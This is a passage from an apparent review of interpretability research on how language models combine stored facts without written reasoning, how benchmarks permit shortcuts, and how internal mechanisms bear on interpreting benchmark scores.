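Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the two-hop experiment with isolated facts in each position. They also tested a looped network, in which the top four layers have the same weights as the bottom four. Information passes through the same layers twice, so a bridge entity found on the first pass can serve as input to the second. The percentages below are for GPT-style networks trained on symbols or on natural-language questions based on a public knowledge database:

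| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network, symbols | Looped network, symbols | Looped network, natural language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training questions | Used in training questions | Perfect | 100 | 100 |
| Isolated | Used in training questions | Improves late in training | 97 | 98 |
| Used in training questions | Isolated | Near chance | 97 | 79 |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84 | 66 |

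The ordinary network's problem is evidently with the second hop. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the first hop worked. They replaced the bridge entity's representation at layer 5 with one taken from a different fact about the same entity, and late in training the network usually still gave the right answer, even when the replacement came from an isolated fact.

When the network answers a question about an isolated fact, its lower layers find the answer by layer 5. From there, a simple linear formula predicts the final activity almost perfectly. Such questions therefore train the upper layers to output an answer but not to look one up.

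Balesni and colleagues suggest a related problem in larger models. A model learns to output "Hay" when it learns about Russ's marriage, but it receives "Hay" as input when it learns where Hay was born. The internal representation that leads it to write a name may not be one it can use to look up a fact about that person. This could explain why storing the facts in the right order didn't help.

The looped network offers some support for this idea. Its representation of the bridge entity at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 means the same direction) to the one it forms at layer 1 when the entity appears in the input. In the ordinary network, the similarity was about zero. However, all of these networks were small, and looping worked less well on natural language than on symbols.

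### How much training silent combination needs

Longer chains require far more training examples. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained a small GPT-2-style network on invented facts about 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". All the facts appeared on their own, and the training data also included combined questions without steps. The smallest amounts they tested that produced over 80% accuracy on new questions were:

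| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

Training on half the required number of three-hop or four-hop questions left accuracy below 7%. The number required rises about tenfold with each added hop, but it makes up a smaller share of all possible questions, so the network isn't just memorizing most of them.

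The main difficulty seems to be the number of ways to combine relations. With only one possible relation in each of the first two hops, the network learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples. Teaching it two-hop questions first, then three-hop and four-hop ones, reduced the number of examples needed for four-hop questions from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing all the questions together from the start helped much less.

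Patching showed that the four-hop network found the bridge entities one after another in successive layers. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of layers L needed for k hops, assuming that attention doesn't depend on which person the question starts from:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the numerical precision in bits, d is the length of the residual stream vector, and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The limit is very loose. With 16-bit precision, 12 heads and a vector of 768 numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula doesn't explain why four hops are hard for a network of this size.

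Training on two-hop questions helps with only some facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some people, the training text also included two-hop statements, such as when the person's friend was born. The others appeared only in statements of single facts.

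For people with no two-hop statements in the text, the models correctly answered up to 97% of single-hop questions but only 1–2% of two-hop questions. None of the nine kinds of extra text tested changed this. For people with such statements, two-hop accuracy reached 76% when at least some of the statements left the friend unnamed, but stayed at 2% when all of them named the friend. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at chance for both groups.

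Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see people in combined statements before it can combine facts about them. They suspect that even the successful models learned associations about particular people instead of a general method. Some of the 76% may also be recall, because the training text stated combined facts about these people.

Karmim and colleagues' conclusion is too broad if it means that every person in a question must have appeared in two-hop statements. Balesni and colleagues' fictional programmers never had, yet Llama answered some questions about them. Karmim and colleagues' experiment can't show whether both facts need that exposure, because the people without two-hop statements had friends and enemies only among themselves. The result would be the same if only the second fact needed it, as in Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network.

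### Natural facts in newer models

In January 2026, Greenblatt reported tests of whether models can combine facts without writing out their reasoning, using only natural facts. One question was "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. To make shortcuts unlikely, Greenblatt linked unrelated facts and chose question types for which always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the combined ones when it could reason in writing.

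The table shows accuracy without written steps, in percent, with and without filler tokens (here, a count from 1 to 300):

| | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions right. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

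Gemini's drop from two hops to three is about what we'd expect if each additional hop succeeded 60% of the time, since 60% of 60% is 36%. By the same reasoning, it should get about 22% of four-hop questions right. It did much worse, which suggests a further obstacle, such as running out of layers, though the mix of questions also differed with the number of hops.

The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the beginning of the model's answer to discourage reasoning, and counted a response as wrong if it included any. He estimated a slightly under 10% chance that undisclosed reasoning had greatly inflated the results. Near-chance performance on four hops makes this less likely, because hidden written steps should have helped there too. The unusual setup could also have made Gemini perform worse.

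Greenblatt also asked models to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death, a question that the AI researcher Leo Gao had posed in 2023 as a test for future models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly, 92 + 76 = 168, in all 128 attempts. This question is easier than a chain because a model can look up both numbers in parallel.

Gao's harder question requires a model to add two facts and then use the sum to find a third. The answer is lead (82), the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini got this right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 never did. On a larger set of similar questions, Gemini scored 36.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 7.3%, although both got over 85% of simple sums of two facts right.

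Opus 4.5 did far better when the prompt contained tables of the relevant facts. When the prompt repeated the problem and tables, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and over 75% of the four-hop questions. So it can follow a chain of links without writing out the steps. Its main difficulty seems to be retrieving each fact from its weights at the right moment, which fits the explanation that stored facts are available only in certain layers.

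### Why invented and natural facts give different results

Zhang and colleagues' table suggests why Llama failed with two invented facts but sometimes succeeded with one. Both facts about a test couple were isolated, while only the first fact in the Scala example was. The model's original training text probably contained many passages that implied Scala without naming it, where knowing the language's creator helped to predict the next word. If so, the model may have stored that fact where it can use it for a second hop. Combining a natural first fact with an invented second one should then fail, but Balesni and colleagues didn't test this.

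The balance of Balesni and colleagues' training data may also have mattered. For each training couple, the model saw two single facts and one combined question. Memorizing the combined answer would take one extra stored item, as would storing the second copy of the birthplace that the general method needs. By Wang and colleagues' reasoning, training therefore did little to favor the general method. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge this possible weakness, but note that ordinary training text may be no better balanced.

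Tests on natural facts have the opposite problem, because the model may have read the combined answer in training. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. The best models still combined the facts 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. An average score over natural questions therefore depends heavily on which bridge entities they involve. The gap may exist because training text uses countries as unstated links much more often than years.

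### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

The strongest models can now answer some four-hop questions. In September 2026, Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, many of them newly written, and told both models to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer.

One group of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to a capital city's airport. The questions identify the city in increasingly indirect ways, and accuracy, in percent, falls accordingly:

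| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100 | 30 |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four to five hops when at least one fact is fairly obscure, compared with two to three for Sol. The test was small and informal, and Astra may have skipped steps, for instance by guessing the city from a mention of the Danube.

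A broader test supports the same conclusion. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates that Astra's time horizon without written steps is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and reports much better performance on chained lookups. But Subramani points out that Astra still fails some chained questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, so a long time horizon doesn't guarantee success on a short chain of facts.

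Astra's design may be part of the explanation. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that the model is looped, though Raschka calls such accounts rumours. Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, much as it does in Zhang and colleagues' small networks. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, according to Subramani, who finds this unconvincing without a specific mechanism. Comparing Astra with Sol can't show whether looping caused the improvement, because the models may differ in many other ways. A better test would compare looped and ordinary versions of a large model trained on the same text.

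## Telling composition from shortcut on a single question

Even when a model has learned both facts needed for a two-hop question, it can answer without combining them. Take the question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actor Scarlett Johansson was born?" She was born in 1984, and Los Angeles hosted the Games that year, so the answer is the United States. A model that composes the two facts goes through 1984, the bridge entity. But it could also reach the same answer through a stored link between Johansson, who is American, and the United States, or because the United States is a frequent answer to questions about countries.

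### Shortcuts in open-book benchmarks

Researchers first studied such shortcuts in benchmarks that supply the text needed for the answer. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained a model that read each paragraph separately, so it couldn't combine them. The model scored 67 F1 (a measure of word overlap with the right answer, up to 100), while the best systems at the time scored about 70. People scored 87 with all ten paragraphs and 82 when one of the two necessary paragraphs was missing.

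The researchers also sorted 100 questions that link two paragraphs through a bridge entity:

| What the question required | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Both steps | 27 |
| One step, mostly because only one candidate in the paragraphs was of the right type | 35 |
| Only part of the question | 26 |
| A single fact | 8 |
| Unclear, because the listed answer was wrong or ambiguous | 4 |

For example, one question asked for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects, but only one of the ten paragraphs was about an animal. Another described the founder of Kaiser Ventures at length, although the company's name was enough to identify him.

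These scores are outdated because they come from 2019 models, but they led to benchmarks designed to block shortcuts. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) linked two facts only if a trained model failed the second question with the bridge entity hidden. In the Olympics example, the model would have to try to name the host country without seeing the year. A model restricted to one step scored 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on older benchmarks.

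Trivedi and colleagues also explain why longer questions don't necessarily prevent shortcuts. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes k steps with probability at most pᵏ. If it can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability r, adding steps doesn't lower r. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, composing works better than the shortcut on two-step questions (81% versus 70%) but worse on four-step questions (66% versus 70%).

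A recent audit suggests that models still don't need all the text in these benchmarks. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took questions that DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max had answered correctly and removed the text for one step at a time. This prevented a right answer in only 16.6% of cases on HotpotQA, 17.0% on the similar benchmark 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 27.4% on MuSiQue. Removing unrelated text of similar length had almost no effect.

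A model can give the same answer after the removal without having taken a shortcut. Without the paragraph about Johansson's birth, it may remember that she was born in 1984 and still use the year as a step. When Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and added chains of facts leading to wrong answers, the figure rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Invented names prevent a model from recalling either the separate facts or the final answer, so the rise doesn't show which kind of recall had helped on the original questions.

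### Closed-book questions with fewer shortcuts

The Johansson question comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, which tested 41 models on questions that required recalling both facts. To make it unlikely that a model had stored a direct link between a question's first entity and its answer, the researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept the question only if no document mentioned both. They dropped questions with revealing names, such as the University of Washington. For each model, they excluded questions it answered correctly when the prompt didn't name the person or university. The Johansson question would fail their rules, because the host country is also where she was born.

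This left 7,232 questions, a set they call SOCRATES. They measured how often a model answered correctly without written steps when it knew both facts. The results for the two best models, in percent, were as follows:

| | Country as bridge | Year as bridge | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 5.7 | 7.6 |

The overall figures are low mainly because 96% of the questions have a year as their bridge entity. The average across models was about three times as high on a set with almost the same mix of question types but no precautions against shortcuts.

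GPT-4o's overall rate rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it wrote out its steps. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step silently and hinting that it should use the bridge entity didn't help. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones chain facts silently much more often, as the previous section describes.

Even the low figures for years may be too high. Most of these questions ask who won a Nobel Prize or a golf tournament in the year someone was born. A model with only a rough idea of the person's birth decade could narrow the answer to about ten winners and sometimes pick the right one. The researchers' check for guesses doesn't catch this, because it removes the person from the question.

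### Testing the Johansson question

Removing suspicious questions from a benchmark makes shortcuts less likely overall, but it doesn't show whether a model used one on a particular question. Four tests can help determine this.

The first test is to ask for each fact separately. If a model can't give Johansson's birth year but still answers "United States", it has probably used a shortcut. It might instead have the wrong birth year, such as 1996, when Atlanta hosted the Games, and still reach the right answer by composition.

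Next, researchers can look for 1984 in the model's activity. This is harder than looking for Texas, because many tokenizers have no single token for 1984. The basic J-lens reads only single tokens, and in Llama 3 the first token of both 1984 and 1988 is 198. Patchscopes avoids the problem by having the model write the entity out. In the SOCRATES experiments on Mistral 7B, Patchscopes found the bridge entity less often when it was a year than when it was a country.

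Replacing 1984 with 1988 is the most informative test, because composition would then lead to South Korea, an answer neither shortcut would produce. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) supports this kind of test with small networks trained to use different methods. Replacing the intermediate item had no effect on the preference between answers in a network that had learned a fixed table of two-hop answers, but it had a large effect in a network trained to compose. Both networks answered every question in the table correctly, but on new questions with two possible answers, the first was right 49% of the time and the second 98%.

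A swap can fail because researchers made it in the wrong place. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) had Gemma-3-4B complete sentences with the capital of the state containing a particular city. For Dallas, they could read "Texas" both at the word "Dallas" and at the last word of the prompt. Across 40 pairs of US cities, swapping the state at the city's name produced the new state's capital in 92% of cases. The same swap at the last word did so in at most 8%.

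If no lens can represent 1984, researchers can copy activity from a prompt about someone born in 1988. The two prompts should otherwise be as similar as possible. Yao and colleagues, for instance, patched between questions that differed in one bridge entity but shared the others. The actor Emma Stone would be a good choice because she is also American. But if the prompt about her also asks about the Olympics, the copied activity could already contain the answer "South Korea". Asking who won the Nobel Peace Prize in the year Stone was born would avoid this.

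The last test is to suppress 1984. If the model still answers correctly, it may have another route to the answer, or it may have relied on 1984 and then guessed the United States, which is a likely guess for this question. The test is more informative when the right answer is one the model would rarely guess.

If the model knows both facts, the other results could combine as follows:

| 1984 readable? | Answer after swap to 1988 | Answer without 1984 | Most likely explanation |
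|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | South Korea | Another country | The model composed the facts |
| Yes | South Korea | United States | It has both routes, or it guessed once 1984 was gone |
| Yes | United States | United States | It used a shortcut, or the interventions missed the place where it uses the year |
| No | South Korea | Another country | It composed the facts, but the readout missed the year |
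| No | United States | United States | It used a shortcut, or the year is in a form the methods can't detect |
| Yes or no | Not a country | Not a country | The interventions disrupted the model |

The second pattern resembles the Dallas case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where two routes also coexist. The swap in that case didn't show how much each route normally contributes. Zahedi and colleagues' swaps don't either, because they inserted the new state at four times the strength of the old one. It would be more informative to suppress each route separately and compare how far the probability of the right answer falls.

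The tests can also disagree. On questions about cities outside the United States, Zahedi and colleagues found that the capital became readable at the last word no later than the country in 77% of cases, which suggests a memorized link between city and capital. But swapping the country at the city's name produced the new capital in 98% of pairs, compared with 85% for swapping the city itself, so the model can use the country to produce the capital. The swaps are the better evidence here, though a memorized link could still contribute when nobody intervenes.

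### Labels for individual questions

Studies that label individual questions by internal evidence are rare, and the closest one gives no error rate. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied 18 two-step tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish, or finding a film's director and then the director's year of birth. Llama 3 3B answered each question immediately after ten solved examples. When it got the question and both separate steps right, they used the logit lens to find how high the middle result ranked among all tokens:

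score = 1 / best rank at any layer

A score of at least 0.5 means the middle result ranked first or second at some layer, which they treat as a sign of composition. A score below 0.1 means it never reached the top ten, which suggests a direct route. Of the questions they analysed, 82% fell into one of these two groups, and the share was 77–85% in four other models. Six of the 18 tasks had too few suitable questions to include.

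The middle step appeared for nearly all the questions about Spanish opposites but almost none of those about directors. Direct routes were most common in tasks where roughly the same shift takes any input's vector to its answer's vector. A direct route therefore doesn't require a separately stored answer for each question.

To check the labels, Khandelwal and Pavlick copied activity between tasks that share a first step but differ in the second, such as finding a word's opposite and then translating it into German or Spanish. This generally affected answers more on questions labelled as composed than on those labelled as direct. That supports the labels on average, but it doesn't show how many individual labels are wrong.

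The "direct" label is the less reliable of the two, because it depends on not finding an intermediate result. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens ranked the relevant entity in the top ten for 78% of facts where the text stated it, but for at most 0.1% where it was an unstated bridge. In Gemma-3-4B, Zahedi and colleagues could typically read the state at the city's name from layer 7 with the J-lens, but only from layer 22 with the logit lens. Khandelwal and Pavlick searched every position in the question and got similar results with a version of Patchscopes. These checks make such misses less likely but don't rule them out.

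*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* also tested how well a readout predicts success on individual questions. The researchers changed facts that models had learned, then asked two-hop questions that depended on the new facts. A comparable edit would teach a model that Johansson was born in 1988, so that a stored link would still produce "United States" but composition would produce "South Korea". With three editing methods, the models got 36–45% of questions right when the bridge mostly read as the new entity, and 14–24% of the rest. The readout is informative, but the models still gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions with the right bridge.

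Written steps don't reliably show whether a model composed its answer or used a shortcut, either. When Zahedi and colleagues told Gemma-3-4B to reason step by step, the J-lens ranked the right answer first before the model wrote any reasoning on 43% of the two-fact questions the model got right. It ranked a plausible wrong answer first at most 5% of the time. They didn't test whether the model used this early answer, so the written steps may still have affected the final one.

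Training records can give good evidence about single questions, but so far they have done so for only a few. OLMo 7B's training text is public, so the SOCRATES researchers could confirm that a question's first entity and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. At some point in training, the model knew both facts needed to answer 110 such questions, and it answered 13 of these correctly at some stage. For 12 of the 13, it began answering correctly only after it had learned both facts.

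To measure how often the labels are wrong, researchers would need questions for which they already know whether the model composes the answer or uses a shortcut. They could create such questions by teaching one model some combined answers directly and training it to compose others from separate facts. They could then check whether the internal tests distinguish the two groups.

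## What a mechanism says about a benchmark score

A benchmark score averages over many questions, so interpreting it doesn't require a label for each answer. It does require some idea of which kinds of question the model's method can handle. Suppose a model gets 97% of 1,000 three-digit additions right, and its developers conclude that it can add. Evidence about the model's internal mechanism bears on that conclusion through an argument with five steps:

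1. The conclusion covers a whole range of problems, including longer sums and sums inside stories.
2. The test contains only a small part of that range.
3. Extending the result to the rest assumes that the model's method works equally well there.
4. Research on the mechanism can show where the method stops working.
5. The score therefore supports the conclusion only within those limits.

### What a sample of questions supports

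Developers can avoid much of the problem by drawing narrower conclusions from scores, since these need less evidence than general ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends that researchers state exactly what they want to infer from a score and the conditions under which that inference holds, then give the evidence for and against those conditions.

A small sample can be enough to estimate a model's accuracy. A test of 1,000 questions covers about 0.1% of the 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. If the developers drew the questions at random, the model's accuracy on all 810,000 is very likely between 96% and 98%, whether it calculates the answers or looks them up.

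But most benchmarks aren't random samples. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. Even a random sample can miss rare kinds of problem. If one problem in a thousand is of a certain kind, 37% of random 1,000-question tests won't include it. And no sample of three-digit sums includes longer ones. Evidence about the mechanism is most useful for the kinds of problem that a sample leaves out.

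### Whether the same method works elsewhere

Some methods carry over to new kinds of problem, but others don't. Llama-3-8B uses many of the same late-layer neurons for sums written in digits, in code and in stories. In contrast, models could chain facts without writing out the intermediate answer when that answer was a country, but rarely when it was a year.

Sometimes the evidence is ambiguous. In GPT-NeoX-20B, Baeumel and colleagues found that the right answer to additions with numbers up to 99 could appear as early as layer 26 and usually ranked first by layers 32 to 34. With numbers up to 520, it appeared around layers 35 to 40 and ranked first only in the last layer, 44. They suggest that the model may use different mechanisms for easy and hard sums, but a single mechanism could also need more layers when it has more candidate answers to tell apart.

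Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested more directly whether a model's answers stay correct when its usual mechanism stays intact. One task asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether an item's price was between two bounds. Researchers already knew where the model represents its comparisons with the bounds. For each new question, the team copied the activity from there into prompts the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the answers changed accordingly. If they did, the team predicted that the model had answered the new question correctly.

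The table compares this check with two other predictors. The figures are the probability that a predictor rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Predictor | Usual prompts | Prices in another currency |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Check of the mechanism | 0.91 | 0.86 |

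The ordinary probe did best on the usual prompts but lost most of its predictive value when the currency changed, while the check of the mechanism lost little. Across five tasks with two such changes each, the mechanism check was the best predictor in 8 of the 10 cases.

This supports the idea that a score extends to new problems as far as the mechanism does, at least when researchers know the mechanism well. But on the usual form of MMLU, the model's confidence was a slightly better predictor than the check (0.81 against 0.79). Huang and colleagues think this is because MMLU questions have little in common except the multiple-choice format, so the known mechanism covers only a small part of what the model does. Many other popular benchmarks have questions that are just as varied.

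### A failure predicted from the mechanism

Researchers correctly predicted from a mechanism that the "@@" characters would disrupt Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks. In a case closer to benchmarks, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how models check sums. In *The Validation Gap*, they gave four small models short worked solutions and asked whether each was valid. One solution states that 5 + 8 = 16 and concludes that Jane has 13 apples.

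In the lower and middle layers, the researchers found attention heads that respond to whether the digits of the calculated result match those of the final answer. These heads compare the two written numbers with each other, not with the true sum. The models should therefore miss a mistake that appears in both places, as when 5 + 8 = 16 and Jane has 16 apples. The results, in percent, confirmed this. To get credit, a model had to reject the faulty solution and accept a correct version of it:

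| Model | Mistake in the sum only | Same mistake in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5 | 41.0 |

All four models got every sum right when they had to complete it themselves. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, after the comparison had taken place. Adding activity from layer 22 to layer 1 raised accuracy on the repeated mistakes by around 81 percentage points.

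A benchmark containing only mistakes in the sum would have given Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B a score of 99% for detecting arithmetic errors, and more questions of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. The prediction was not entirely blind, because the paper describes how the heads behave on repeated mistakes before it reports the models' accuracy on them. The mechanism also only partly explains the results for Phi-3-Mini, which caught 41% of the repeated mistakes and so must have some other way to check.

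A mechanism that explains a model's successes doesn't always predict its failures. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small names the recipient in sentences where one named person gives something to another. They tested four circuits for this task, one found by hand and three by automated methods. The circuits chose the same name as the full model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong, and they gave the right name on the rest.

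Something outside these circuits must therefore contribute to the mistakes. When the researchers added 63 attention-head positions to the hand-made circuit, it reproduced 75.1% of the errors instead of 14.2%, and it still agreed with the model almost as often on right answers. In the sum-checking models, however, the method was limited because the heads compared the wrong things. Knowing the mechanism can reveal limits of that kind, but the model may still fail on problems within them.

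### Scores that are too high or too low

The 99% score for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B overstates its skill. A score can also understate a model's skill if the model computes the right value but doesn't output it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) looked for such values in Gemma 2 2B. They recorded the model's internal activity at the equals sign of 800 three-digit sums, half of which it got wrong. They probed for the first digit of the answer, where most of the mistakes occurred.

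In the last layers, one probe had about 92% accuracy at reading the digit the model was about to write, and another had over 90% accuracy at reading the correct digit. The model's output was wrong half the time, so the second probe can't simply have been reading that output. It probably wasn't adding the numbers itself either, because no probe could read the answer at layer 5, where probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88–100% accuracy.

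Sun and colleagues conclude that the model probably holds partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probe refines. This is less than a finished answer that the model fails to output. The correct sums that Llama 3.1 8B computes before giving wrong months are better evidence that a benchmark score can understate a model's skill, because the model could use those sums when researchers moved them into an addition prompt. The evidence that models compute correct counts but don't output them is more mixed.

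Wen and colleagues also corrected some of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits by combining probe readings of the column sum and the carry. The original score was accurate for someone who only needs right answers, but too low as a measure of what the network can compute.

The same kind of probe can predict which answers will be wrong. Sun and colleagues compared the digit the model was about to write with the correct one, and predicted with 90–95% accuracy whether the first digit would be right, compared with 50% by guessing. Probes trained on these bare sums were also about 85% accurate on the written steps of addition problems based on GSM8K.

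These figures come from sets with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes such a detector look more useful than it would be on a strong model. Suppose a model gets 970 of 1,000 sums right, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. It would flag 27 of the 30 mistakes, but also 97 right answers. A model may still fail to correct the mistakes that a detector finds. When Sun and colleagues asked Gemma to redo 178 wrong steps that the detector had flagged, it corrected at most 11.8%.

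### Objections to the argument

A sceptic could object that a broad enough behavioural test makes it unnecessary to look inside the model. Anyone could have thought of repeating the mistake in Jane's apples, and the problem finally showed up in the models' accuracy. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known shortcut that researchers found by changing the questions. When asked whether one sentence follows from another, models often gave the right answer after seeing only one of the sentences.

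The best reply is that a tester has to know what to vary. Huang and colleagues point out that there are far too many possible inputs for behavioural testing to be comprehensive. A mechanism helps researchers choose which inputs to test, and an ordinary test can then show whether the model handles them correctly. Evidence from inside the model is therefore useful for interpreting a score but not always necessary. Lee and colleagues argue that such evidence can serve as evaluation only if it produces falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims, and that many current findings do not.

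Another objection is that heuristics and algorithms differ only in degree, so a mechanism has no sharp limits. That may be true, but the argument doesn't need sharp limits. For example, Wen and colleagues' formula for noisy carries in Qwen3-4B, with the noise level they estimated, gives these error rates:

| Fractional part of the carry potential | Wrong carries (%) |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 4 |
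| Always between 0.25 and 0.75 | Practically 0 |
| Always within 0.05 of a whole number | 32 |

The same model could therefore look perfect or quite poor at carrying, depending on which sums a benchmark includes. This is true whether we call the model's method a heuristic or an imprecise algorithm.

The complaint that most mechanisms come from small models and few prompts is harder to answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns against interpretations that go beyond their evidence. Even small models range from 3.4% to 41.0% on repeated mistakes, so a limit found in one model can't be assumed to apply to another. But it does suggest a test that researchers can easily run on any model, which is to try repeated mistakes on it without access to its internal activity.

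Most published scores come from models that write out steps or use tools. The findings are still relevant to each written step. Sun and colleagues' probes worked on such steps, and a model that checks its own solution has much the same task as the models that read about Jane's apples.

The objection largely succeeds when models can use tools. The makers of GSM8K gave their model a calculator, and Bean and colleagues recommend that the benchmark itself have models write an expression for the scoring program to evaluate. A limit on the model's arithmetic would then have little effect on the score. The score would depend mainly on how the model chooses the operations, which researchers have studied much less.

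### Matching a mechanism to a named skill

Even a well-understood mechanism is relevant to a benchmark score only if it is part of the skill the benchmark is named for, and those names may not separate skills well. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different skills, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more like each other than like a knowledge benchmark, but often they didn't. Similarly, the ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, was closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks.

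These correlations don't show that a model uses one mechanism for both skills. The open models had between 0.5 and 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so most benchmarks would rank them similarly. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) takes the more direct approach of disabling the parameters that matter most for a particular ability and measuring how much accuracy on the benchmark falls. This could show that a benchmark depends on something other than the skill it is meant to measure, though disabling parameters can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the targeted ability.

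How much a mechanism can contribute also depends on what makes a test valid. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben compares three accounts of validity in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026). In Denny Borsboom's causal account, a skill must exist in the test-taker and cause the differences in scores. In Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, the evidence must justify how people interpret and use the scores. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, a skill gets its meaning from its relations to other skills and to particular tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13.

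Mechanisms matter most directly in the causal account, because they could show that a skill exists inside a model. Freiesleben doubts that they show this yet for skills like reasoning, since the known mechanisms are for narrow behaviours such as addition. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models, partly because it doesn't require an internal component that corresponds to reasoning.

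His doubt is reasonable for broad skills but less so for narrow ones. The five-step argument doesn't depend on the causal account, and it fits well with the inferential account, in which a mechanism is one piece of evidence about how far a score extends. Lin calls it "mechanistic substitution" when a model produces its answers by a different process from the one an interpretation of the score assumes. This matters a great deal if people conclude from a score that a model can check a calculation when it only compares two written numbers.
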